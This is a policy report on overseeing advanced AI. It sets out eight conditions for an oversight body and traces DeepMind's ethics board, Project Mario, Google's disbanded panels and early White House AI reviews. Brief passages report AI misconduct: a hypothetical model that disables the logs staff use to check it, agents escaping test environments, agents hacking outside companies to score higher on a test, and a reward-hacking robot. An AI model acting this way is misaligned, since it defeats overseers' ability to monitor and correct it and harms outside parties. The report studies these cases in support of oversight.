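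In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by concentrating on the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers. Cost is much easier to measure than generality, but a fixed cost threshold would not work for long. By their figures, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. At those rates, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $80 million two years later.

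Legislation also tends to lag behind technology, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that rules for particular uses of AI would ever reach basic research. Goertzel and his co-author suspected that governments would wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious, as the Soviet satellite had done for space technology in 1957. That might be too late, because human-level AI could follow soon afterwards, while a new arms-control treaty would take much longer to negotiate. Bengio and colleagues suggest passing laws in advance, with requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. A legislature that doubts AGI is near can agree to this at little risk, because the strict rules will not apply if it is right.

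Regulation would also have to be global, since one country that refused to cooperate could cause a catastrophe. The economist James Miller feared that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike. Miller and McGinnis both thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research usually needs large investments, which other countries might detect. The billion-dollar supercomputers of 2024 support their point, at least for the most advanced systems.

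Even a global law might not change how developers work. Those who saw the rules as a nuisance and the danger as overblown could comply only with the letter of the law. Convincing governments might therefore not be enough, because regulators would also need the support of the much larger number of developers. Interest groups would also lobby over the rules, some to speed up AGI and others to slow it down.

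### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn added

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), first written in 2016. The paper proposes twelve "desiderata", or desirable features of policy, that people with very different politics should all want more of if machines far more intelligent than humans are on the way. Some concern the distribution of wealth or the treatment of digital minds, but about half bear on the design of an oversight body.

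Three of the guarantees are about how such a body makes decisions. It needs technical understanding and wisdom, which here means getting the most important things roughly right and being able to admit a mistake. Hiring advisers is not enough, because someone still has to choose the right experts and understand them. The body also needs speed, since a treaty may take years to negotiate and events could move much faster. The alternative is the ability to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. Finally, it needs adaptability, because rules that made sense before superintelligence may stop making sense. For example, if an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, a person's consent would no longer be good evidence that the deal was fair.

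Other desiderata concern what the decisions should achieve. "AI safety" means that developers have methods for making AI behave as intended, and that they work in conditions that encourage them to use the best ones. "Conditional stabilization" means that if a failure to cooperate would otherwise lead to catastrophe, someone can take drastic measures in time, such as intensive global surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge. "Continuity" means, among other things, avoiding an unnecessary concentration of wealth and power. "Universal benefit" means that everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

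Bostrom and colleagues offered these as criteria for judging concrete proposals and left the proposals to others. The criteria are hard to apply to an actual institution, because nobody can check whether a company's ethics board has wisdom the way they can check who appoints its members.

### Eight conditions

The eight conditions below turn these proposals, obstacles and desiderata into things an outsider could check. The list is this report's own synthesis, and another reader of the same sources might divide it differently.

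| Condition | What it requires | What would show that a body meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The overseer can see what developers are building before release, whether or not they want to show it. | Its staff have examined an unreleased system under a right that the developer cannot withdraw. |
| Competence | The overseer can judge technical evidence for itself. | Its own staff have found a fault that the developer missed, or disproved a developer's claim. |
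| Authority to stop | The overseer can delay or forbid the training, release or use of a system. | A law or contract obliges developers to obey a halt order, and one has obeyed. |
| Independence | Developers cannot choose, pay or dismiss the overseers, who gain nothing from a favourable decision. | Public records show who appoints and pays them and what shares they hold. |
| Durability | The body keeps its powers when leaders, owners or governments change, or when using them becomes expensive. | It has come through such a change with its powers intact. |
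| Reach over rivals | The same requirements apply to every developer able to build a comparable system. | No leading developer, at home or abroad, is exempt. |
| Accountability of the overseer | People outside the body can learn its reasons, challenge its decisions and remove members who abuse or neglect their power. | It publishes its reasons, and a working procedure exists for appeals and removals. |
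| Ability to revise the rules | The body can update its tests and requirements as AI changes. | It has changed a rule in response to new evidence before the next generation of systems arrived. |

An oversight body that has never stopped anything may lack the power to do so, or may never have had a reason to. The wording of the law or contract is then the best available evidence of its power, but it is weaker evidence than a record of use.

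The information condition comes from Wilson's registration and inspection scheme, and from the danger that developers will obey only the letter of the rules. Bengio and colleagues want legal protection for whistleblowers, and full access for outside auditors from the start of a system's development. After AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, LawAI concluded that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

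Bostrom and colleagues include competence among their desiderata. American regulators lacked the expertise to examine Toyota's software themselves and needed NASA to do it. Wilson thought judges had a similar problem. Many US federal courts admit expert evidence only if it rests on scientific knowledge, which generally has to be testable, and they also consider whether scientists generally accept it. Nobody can run a test of human extinction, so Wilson wanted special science courts whose judges understood the technology and had to consider minority scientific opinions.

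Posner's board, Wilson's treaty and the review boards all included the power to forbid research. This power is weaker if the overseer must prove that a system is dangerous, because a system whose safety is uncertain can then go ahead. It has to wait if the developer must prove that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on developers, as aviation and medical device regulators do. They add that this is acceptable even to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because it is easy to show that a weak system is safe.

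Wilson illustrated the need for independence with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, the laboratory that built it, had its own scientists assess whether it could cause a catastrophe. They found no significant risk, and nothing disastrous happened, but the public had to trust people whose careers depended on the machine. Lobbying creates the same conflict of interest across a whole industry.

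Durability has the least support in the proposals, which focus more on creating an oversight body than on keeping it. The main reasons for including it are short election cycles, one-sided lobbying and the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. The need to cover rivals follows from the survey's point about uncooperative countries and from the race model.

The accountability condition comes mainly from opponents of regulation. A reviewer in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, complained that each remedy in Posner's book gave more power to the state, which "poses the greatest danger of all to human life". Even people who reject that claim can want some check on a body that can shut down an industry. Universal benefit also supports accountability, since people who bear a risk have a fair claim to know how it is being managed for them. The last condition, the ability to revise the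 rules, comes from the adaptability desideratum and the falling cost of training.

### A failed test a week before release

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a model, its engineers find that in 3 of 200 trial runs the model switched off the logs that staff use to check its work. If all eight conditions hold, the company has to report this within a day. The overseer's engineers repeat the test and see the same behaviour. Three days after the discovery, the overseer orders the company to hold the release until it has fixed the fault. The overseer also publishes its reasons and starts testing rival models for the same problem. The company may appeal, but it cannot release the model in the meantime.

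Without information, the overseer learns about the fault after the release, perhaps from a customer whose logs have gone missing.

An overseer that lacks competence is easy to reassure. The company makes a change, runs the test 50 more times, sees no failures and reports the problem solved. But if the model still switches off the logs in 1.5% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%. A competent overseer would ask for at least 200 runs, which would cut the chance of missing the fault to just under 5%.

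An overseer without authority can understand all this and still do no more than write a letter of objection. The company has already announced the date and signed up customers, so it releases the model anyway. Overseers without independence may not object at all. If the chief executive chose them and some of them own shares, they may agree that a 1.5% failure rate is tolerable.

Without durability, a company could obey an order to hold back a faulty model, then release the model unfixed after its new owners dissolve the oversight body. Without reach, the order would bind that company but not its competitor, which could release a model with the same fault that week and take its customers. The public would be no safer, and the company would have learned that reporting a failed test loses customers.

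If the overseer is not accountable, it can stop a model's release without giving reasons, and nobody outside can tell whether the model has a serious fault or an official is doing a competitor a favour. It would be just as hard to catch an overseer who let a dangerous model through. If the body cannot revise its rules, its list of required tests may be three years old and cover help with biological weapons and hacking but not tampering with logs. A model that tampers with logs could then pass every test, and the overseer would have no grounds to act.

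### Where the conditions conflict

No body could meet all eight conditions perfectly, because some of them pull against each other.

Rules that are easy to update are also easy to weaken, so durability conflicts with revision. One way to reduce the conflict is to firmly protect the body's existence and powers while leaving the technical details flexible. Wilson's treaty does roughly this by having experts manage risks from day to day and requiring a vote of the member states to change the treaty itself. Another way is a sunset clause, which gives a law an end date. According to an article in Harvard's JOLT Digest, lawmakers may accept bolder measures if they know the measures will expire, and a clause can set a trial period after which they vote on an extension. This is risky for AI oversight because lobbyists would only have to block the extension vote for the rules to lapse. With the automatic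 triggers that Bengio and colleagues propose, by contrast, the rules can become stricter without a new vote.

An oversight body would need both independence from developers and access to their models, and these conflict. The people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it, and an overseer who relies on a company's goodwill to see the model has a reason not to annoy the company. A legal right of access removes that reason, but experts are still scarce, and many of them have worked for the developers or would like to. Making developers prove safety helps a little, because they have to write down what they know and outsiders can then challenge it. Access also creates a security problem, since every inspector is another person who could leak the model. Carl Shulman, one of the writers in the survey, suggested that machine inspectors might one day see everything and report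 only violations of a treaty. That would require an AI that both sides trusted, and achieving that would be a large part of the treaty's purpose.

An overseer that decides quickly is hard to hold to account. Wilson wanted a period of public comment before major decisions but made an exception for urgent ones, and a decision about a model due out in a week is urgent. The overseer could issue a halt that expires after, say, 30 days unless a court or other outside panel confirms it. This works if a month's delay does little harm, as with most product launches, but less well when the danger is already inside the laboratory and the overseer needs to act within hours.

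Reach is the hardest condition to meet without weakening the body's powers. Countries are more willing to join a treaty that asks little of them, so a body with global membership is likely to have weak powers. A body that could monitor and halt every AI developer in the world, as conditional stabilization might require, would be too powerful for everyone else to check, and such unchecked power is itself one of the long-term risks of AI. Wilson's safeguard was letting member states vote to overrule the experts, but this would not help if most of those states were abusing the power.

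## Google and the DeepMind ethics board

DeepMind's founders used the company's sale to Google in January 2014 to demand oversight that no law required. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started DeepMind in 2010, and its software had mostly been used for games and e-commerce, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. The founders expected it to do far more. In a 2011 interview, cited after the sale in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, Legg said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and called AI the "number 1 risk for this century".

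Google agreed to create an ethics board to oversee the safety of the technology. Facebook had apparently wanted DeepMind too, which helps explain why Google accepted this unusual condition. After signing, the founders could no longer sell to someone else and never had as much bargaining power again.

### What the board was supposed to do

Outsiders learned almost nothing about the board in 2014. Popular Science could not tell who would sit on it, how it would be structured or when Google would have to consult it. Reports disagreed even about the price of DeepMind, which the Center for Journalism Ethics gave as $400 million and The Guardian as £400 million (about $650 million at the time).

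Others proposed policies for the board. James Barrat, who had written a book on the dangers of AI, drew up five with the help of AI researchers. Among other things, he wanted the board to decide when a system may physically harm people, to limit the psychological manipulation of humans, and to prevent "the concentration of excessive power". The last of these would have been awkward for a board inside Google, which was one of the companies most likely to gain excessive power from AGI.

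Two philosophers, Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger, wrote a Forbes article that February whose title called Google's ethics board "mysterious". Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Lin's view that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook. A board like that has no authority to stop anything. By 2019 Selinger was asking for more, including "clear and robust institutional powers", proper membership and transparent standards for the board.

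The fullest description of the board's powers came out five years after the sale, in Hal Hodson's article *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (2019) for The Economist's magazine 1843. Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. One of his sources considered this solid legal protection, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

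If Hodson's sources were right, the founders had won a lot. Futurism, summarising the article, took it to mean that AGI could stay with Hassabis and his team "instead of becoming just another Google technology." This is a strange kind of oversight, because a board made up largely of DeepMind's founders could protect the technology from Google but would do little to protect anyone from the founders' own mistakes. Some of Hodson's sources also doubted that DeepMind would ever build AGI, in which case there would be nothing for the board to control.

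The agreement's other weakness was that it depended on someone deciding when DeepMind had created AGI, which had no agreed definition. Suppose a system can do nine-tenths of the work in a typical office but can't run a laboratory experiment. The founders might call it AGI, but Google, which would earn billions from it, would have a strong incentive to call it a very good narrow product. Unless the agreement specifies who decides, the board's power over AGI could depend on a lawsuit, and Google could be selling the system in the meantime. The text has never become public, so it may well address this.

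### A secret board and a meeting at SpaceX

Google and DeepMind kept the board's membership secret. In October 2017, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* cited a Guardian report that the board had convened in early 2016, but its members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown. Suleyman said at the time that the board dealt with ethical questions about AGI. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described AGI as a problem with a "10-to-30 year outlook".

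The second group in that title was DeepMind Ethics & Society, a new research unit with eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows. It planned to publish all its work on subjects like algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. Quartz saw no indication that it would examine DeepMind's own projects. The unit had no apparent power over DeepMind, and the board that might have had some remained hidden from the public.

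An overseer can have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as the design of an unreleased system, but hiding its members' names is harder to justify. Without the names, outsiders could not check whether the members understood AI or had money at stake in the decisions.

Outsiders did take part in one meeting, in 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a safety council for DeepMind that met only once, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis attended, along with Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, left convinced that the council was a sham and that Google's leaders did not intend to accept limits.

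That is the view from Musk's side, and Musk has since founded an AI company that competes with Google. A simpler reason the council could not have lasted is that in December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory meant as a counterweight to Google. No company would want to show its most sensitive research to people funding a rival. Google would have needed overseers who knew a lot about AI and had no stake in it, and in 2015 few of the rich technology investors it had turned to met both conditions.

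A single meeting in 2015 is hard to reconcile with the board convening in early 2016, and harder to reconcile with Hodson's source describing the founders in 2019 as sitting on it. The council at SpaceX and the board in the agreement may have been separate bodies, or Google may have dropped the outsiders and continued with insiders. Neither Google nor DeepMind has explained the discrepancies.

### Project Mario

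After the SpaceX meeting, the founders tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Google had announced in August 2015 that it would become one of several businesses under a new parent company, Alphabet. This meant that DeepMind might also become a separate business, or something even more independent. Sebastian Mallaby describes the negotiations, known as Project Mario, in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind.

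The plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If decisions took a simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of two independents to overrule the other. This would have been a big improvement on the 2014 board as Hodson described it, because the independents would have held the deciding votes. As the board of a company, it would presumably also have dealt with ordinary decisions long before anyone built AGI.

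Much would have depended on who chose the three independent members. If Alphabet had picked two of them, it could have expected to win every vote, and if the founders had picked two, the public would again have had to trust DeepMind to oversee itself.

The founders proposed several legal forms over the years. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) mentions a partial spinout and the kind of structure that nonprofit groups use. In Britain, nonprofits often register as companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders. That would have mattered for AGI, because directors without shareholders can turn down a profitable product without anyone accusing them of wasting investors' money. Parmy Olson, who broke the news of the talks in the Wall Street Journal, later wrote that the founders called their idea a "global interest company".

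Money was the main difficulty. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. A board that could outvote Alphabet would not have been much use if Alphabet could refuse to pay for the next year's computers. Real independence therefore required Alphabet either to promise long-term funding for research it no longer controlled, or to let DeepMind leave and raise money from other investors, who would be buying into technology that Alphabet had paid for.

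Google's leaders also had less and less reason to give up control of DeepMind. In 2014 DeepMind was a speculative research investment, some distance from Google's main business. Within a few years Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was describing Google as an "AI first" company, and in December 2019 he took charge of Alphabet as well. The Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* described the outcome as part of a wider effort by large technology companies to strengthen their control over AI.

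DeepMind's founders started in 2014 with a reported right to control AGI and spent years asking for more. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, and the news became public in May. According to Singh, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. With that majority, Google no longer had to persuade any independent members.

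An independent DeepMind might not have made the world safer. It would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and investors might have pushed it just as hard as Google did. Google also had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, and would surely have kept building AI without DeepMind. In the 2013 race model, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. The best argument for Project Mario is that its board might have refused something Google wanted, though nobody can know whether it would have.

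In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main group of AI researchers. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Google could no longer spin out DeepMind as a separate unit, because it was now part of the group that built Google's main commercial models.

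### Two outside panels, both gone in 2019

Google and DeepMind also tried oversight by named outsiders. In February 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of nine independent experts to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. New Scientist reported that year that DeepMind had obtained access to patient data, and the arrangement turned out to be "legally inappropriate", as quoted in Quartz. The panel published annual reports, so it was far more open than the ethics board.

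One person who worked with DeepMind Health on this defended the approach in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, arguing that laws are blunt and become easier for large organisations to game as they get more complicated. Laws also set only a minimum standard, which voluntary review can push a company to exceed. This is a fair point about hospital software, where a law already covered patient data and the panel could add to it, but there was no such minimum for AGI.

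The health panel lasted about three years. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that the panel had ended after Google decided to take over DeepMind's health team. A body that exists because a company finds it useful can disappear in an ordinary reorganisation, even if there is no scandal and nobody decides to weaken oversight.

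A second body had collapsed earlier that month. Google's president of global affairs had announced this council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year and contribute to a published report. The problems listed for discussion included facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but not AGI.

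Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment. Google shut the council down on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Walker wrote that the council could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment".

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked about a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Lin complained that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with one lawyer. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of such fast-moving research. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought any such group needed the authority to reject projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish how they choose members, because otherwise nobody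 could tell a "moral compass" from a "rubber stamp".

Google's council would have had the same four meetings and the same lack of power even if all eight members had been uncontroversial. The choice of members still got most of the attention, and *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) also gives it as the cause of the failure. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, said companies are happy to have ethics as daily work, such as running a tool that detects bias, but are "terrified" of ethics as a judgment about whether to drop a whole product line. Google could have ignored the council's advice on either.

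The employees had no formal power over the council either, yet they got rid of it in nine days. Google depended on them in a way it didn't depend on its advisers. But staff pressure is an unreliable substitute for oversight. It works best when many people are angry about something easy to understand, and a subtle flaw in an unreleased model rarely provokes that kind of anger.

### The pledge on weapons

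Google's pledge on weapons also began with its employees. In 2018 many of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. That June Google published its AI Principles, which listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

DeepMind writes in *We want AI to benefit the world* that it has signed public pledges against using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons. Time magazine reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise in the 2014 sale that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. By the time of the report, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts.

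In February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses from its principles. Hassabis was reportedly one of the people who had insisted on the 2014 promise, but in a post published the same day, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Many people who worry about authoritarian governments accept this argument.

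The change didn't necessarily break DeepMind's pledges, which covered weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule after seven years. But Google could make the change without consulting any outside body or getting its approval. In 2019 Selinger had passed on a warning from academics and technology employees that the principles were flexible enough to spare Google any real sacrifice, partly because nobody had clearly defined how to enforce them.

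### Oversight of Google DeepMind in 2026

The main internal reviewer is the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, chaired the council, according to the company's *Responsibility & Safety* page from early 2025. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) added that the council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The company has also published a safety framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities in its models.

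These are real jobs, and an internal council probably sees far more than the outsiders of 2019 would have, but it is still part of the organisation it reviews. If its chairs want to delay a model that Google's chief executive wants to release, they have to persuade their boss.

Google DeepMind works with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* runs for 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". Google could therefore stop cooperating when it most wanted to hide something. Some newer laws on advanced AI also apply to Google and its rivals.

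In 2014 DeepMind was a London company run by its founders. Google reorganised its AI work in August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes Google gathering its AI leadership at its California headquarters, while some of the London staff left.

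A move reported later that month affected oversight more directly. Google was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles its lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access.

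Moving the review team out of DeepMind has some merit, because the team no longer answers to the managers racing to finish the next model. Global affairs is a poor choice, however, because its job includes persuading governments not to pass rules that would hurt Google, and a team that finds an alarming fault in a model is producing evidence for such rules. The team would also be further from the engineers, and might be no more independent than before.

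### Influence from inside

Hassabis had always had a practical reason for being inside Google, whose money and computers would get DeepMind to AGI sooner than it could get there alone. After the talks failed, he also came to defend being part of Google as a way to make AI safer. In Mallaby's account, he ended up putting more weight on having a say in decisions than on formal governance. In his August 2026 memo to staff, he similarly wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that giving up daily management would let him "help influence what is to come".

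A trusted insider hears about a problem early, understands it, and can raise it with the people who decide, while an outside board might not hear about it until months later. Formal powers can also fail when they matter most, if the people holding them misjudge the situation. If Hassabis had left in 2021, Google would have kept building AI with someone who perhaps cared less about the risks.

This kind of influence lasts only as long as the insider's standing in the company, and outsiders can't tell whether it is working. Axios reported that Google's newest large model was months late when Hassabis stepped aside, and that several leading researchers had left for competitors. Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis may have argued privately for more caution and even won on some points, but the public has no way to find out.

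Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, was blunter in 2019, saying he could not imagine an advisory panel's recommendation preventing a company from doing what the market demanded. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, seems to have had a related concern about public companies when he left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. He told the New York Times that the new company, in which Google is an investor, might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

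Hassabis doesn't rely on inside influence alone. In 2026 he proposed an industry standards body to which laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls this plan much better than nothing but insufficient.

### How the board measures up

The table judges the ethics board promised in 2014. The middle column assumes that Hodson's sources described the agreement correctly.

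| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Met, since the founders on the board ran the laboratory. | Met for insiders only. No outsider is on record as having examined a system for the board. |
| Competence | Met, for the same reason. | Unproven. The board never published a finding. |
| Authority to stop | Partly met. The board would control AGI, but apparently not the systems leading up to it. | Untested. There is no public record of it stopping anything. |
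| Independence | Not met. The founders worked for Google and ran the research. | Not met. By 2021 Google planned a board with mostly its own executives. |
| Durability | Met, because a contract bound Google. | Doubtful. Neither company has said whether the agreement survived the events of 2021 and 2023. |
| Reach over rivals | Not met. | Not met. OpenAI appeared within two years of the sale. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Not met. | Not met. The members' names stayed secret. |
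| Ability to revise the rules | Unknown. | Unknown. |

The board best met the conditions that its founders could satisfy by sitting on it, but their membership also meant it could never be independent. Project Mario's nine-member board was a sensible attempt to combine the founders' knowledge with some independence.

If the agreement is still in force, it may soon matter who decides what counts as AGI. The merger has made it just as important who decides what counts as DeepMind's technology. Google's most advanced models now come from a unit that combines DeepMind with Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A lawyer for Google could argue that an AGI built there isn't DeepMind's technology.

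## The first government reviews of AI, 2016 to 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. Governments had paid little attention to long-term AI risk until then. Within a year the White House, a committee of British MPs and the European Parliament had published reviews of AI.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was the most thorough of the first government reviews on long-term risk. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published it on 12 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

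### How the White House gathered evidence

In May 2016 the council set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA. Over the next two months the White House science office held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended. One of them, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control. The office also asked for written comments and received 161.

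MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces parts of the comments that dealt with safety. The people most worried about AGI mainly wanted money for research. Bostrom's institute proposed four topics that it considered ready to start:

- keeping a learning system's behaviour as intended when people can rarely check it
- removing a system's incentive to resist interruption
- preventing destructive solutions that satisfy an objective too literally
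- working out what people want without asking them directly

Nate Soares of MIRI also wanted incentives for developers to work together across companies and countries, so that they would be less likely to race. But he advised against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could save many lives.

The AAAI, whose response said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, made a stricter suggestion. It asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. None of the safety groups MIRI quoted asked for a body that could stop a project, so the White House is not solely to blame for not proposing one.

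### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council's technology committee concluded that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It thought general AI was at least decades away, and that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

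This is a good argument for technical safety research. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, spoke in Pittsburgh. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with colleagues, used a cleaning robot as its main example. A robot rewarded for finding no mess might disable its own vision. OpenAI's agents cheated in a similar way in 2026 when they hacked outside companies to score higher on a test. Research on this kind of cheating was worth funding in 2016 even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

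Other measures depend much more on whether the fear is justified.

| Measure | If the fear is justified | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Research on testing and controlling AI | Worth funding | Worth funding, because ordinary systems also fail |
| AI experts in regulatory agencies | Useful | Useful for cars, drones and medical devices |
| Watching for signs of AGI | Essential | Cheap, and some help in planning for jobs and education |
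| More money for AI research in general | May leave less time to prepare | Good for economic growth |
| Compulsory reports on unreleased systems | Very valuable | Mostly a burden on companies |
| A standing body with power to stop a project | Possibly the only protection | Delays useful products for little benefit |

The White House recommended more funding for general AI research. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. That worry makes sense if AI is an ordinary technology, but if the fears about advanced AI are justified, faster progress could be harmful.

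A standing body with the power to stop projects is more like insurance. People buy fire insurance because they don't know whether their house will burn down, and they wouldn't buy it if they knew it never would. Suppose such a body would cost $100 million a year, including the cost of delays, and would prevent $10 billion of harm a year if the fear is justified and nothing otherwise. It would be worth having if the chance that the fear is justified is above 1%. A government that adopts only measures that make sense whether or not the fear is justified will never create such a body.

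The officials could have replied that they were writing about the near and medium term. If AGI was more than 20 years away, a body with the power to stop it would have had nothing to act on in 2016. A critic in HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* accepted this argument's logic but questioned the assumption that the concerns were long-term.

That assumption was weaker than the officials implied. In the letter introducing the review, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the review cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, four years later. It also cites a study of past technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead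 were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is as much a reason to doubt the officials' forecast as it is to doubt the survey.

If it takes ten years to pass a law, hire experts and learn how to inspect AI systems, a government that expects AGI in 20 years can wait at most ten years before it starts creating an overseer. The United States first required companies to report on their most powerful models in a 2023 executive order, seven years after the review.

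### Watching for milestones

The officials did want some warning. They asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI might be approaching, and got three kinds of answer:

- A single system becomes able to do a wider range of loosely defined tasks. An example would be a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person.
- One method replaces several that researchers had needed for different applications.
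- Researchers solve a specific hard problem, most often "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The review recommended that the subcommittee monitor such milestones, update the list as knowledge advanced, and report regularly to senior officials. The subcommittee would only need to "consider" reporting to the public. The review also recommended that the government monitor progress in other countries, and that companies keep it informed of their own progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon.

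The milestones were well chosen. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a single model could translate between many languages, write poems in Russian, write computer code and answer questions about law. By then, anyone tracking the milestones would have had good reason to alert the White House.

The officials did not specify what the government should do when a system reached a milestone. In an interview with Wired that MIRI quotes, Obama also favoured watching for benchmarks, and expected that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out." He was thinking three to five decades ahead, and a warning of only a few years would be much less useful to a government with no overseer and no plan to create one.

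The government also had no right to the information it needed. Officials noted that commercial laboratories regularly published their findings, but warned that competition might make the laboratories more secretive. Their only remedy was voluntary updates from companies.

The outgoing administration finished one of its tasks a month before Donald Trump became president. On 20 December, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the follow-up study on jobs that the review had recommended.

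In May 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its charter from the National Science and Technology Council listed five functions, none of which was about milestones or long-term risk. They included coordinating federal research, improving access to government data and encouraging programmes that help American competitiveness.

The subcommittee on machine learning and AI survived, at least in name. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) describes it as the new committee's "operations and implementation arm". That November, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) reported on supercomputers, research funding and guidance for driverless cars, but not on progress toward AGI. The subcommittee may have briefed officials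 in private, but neither the charter nor the update mentions such briefings.

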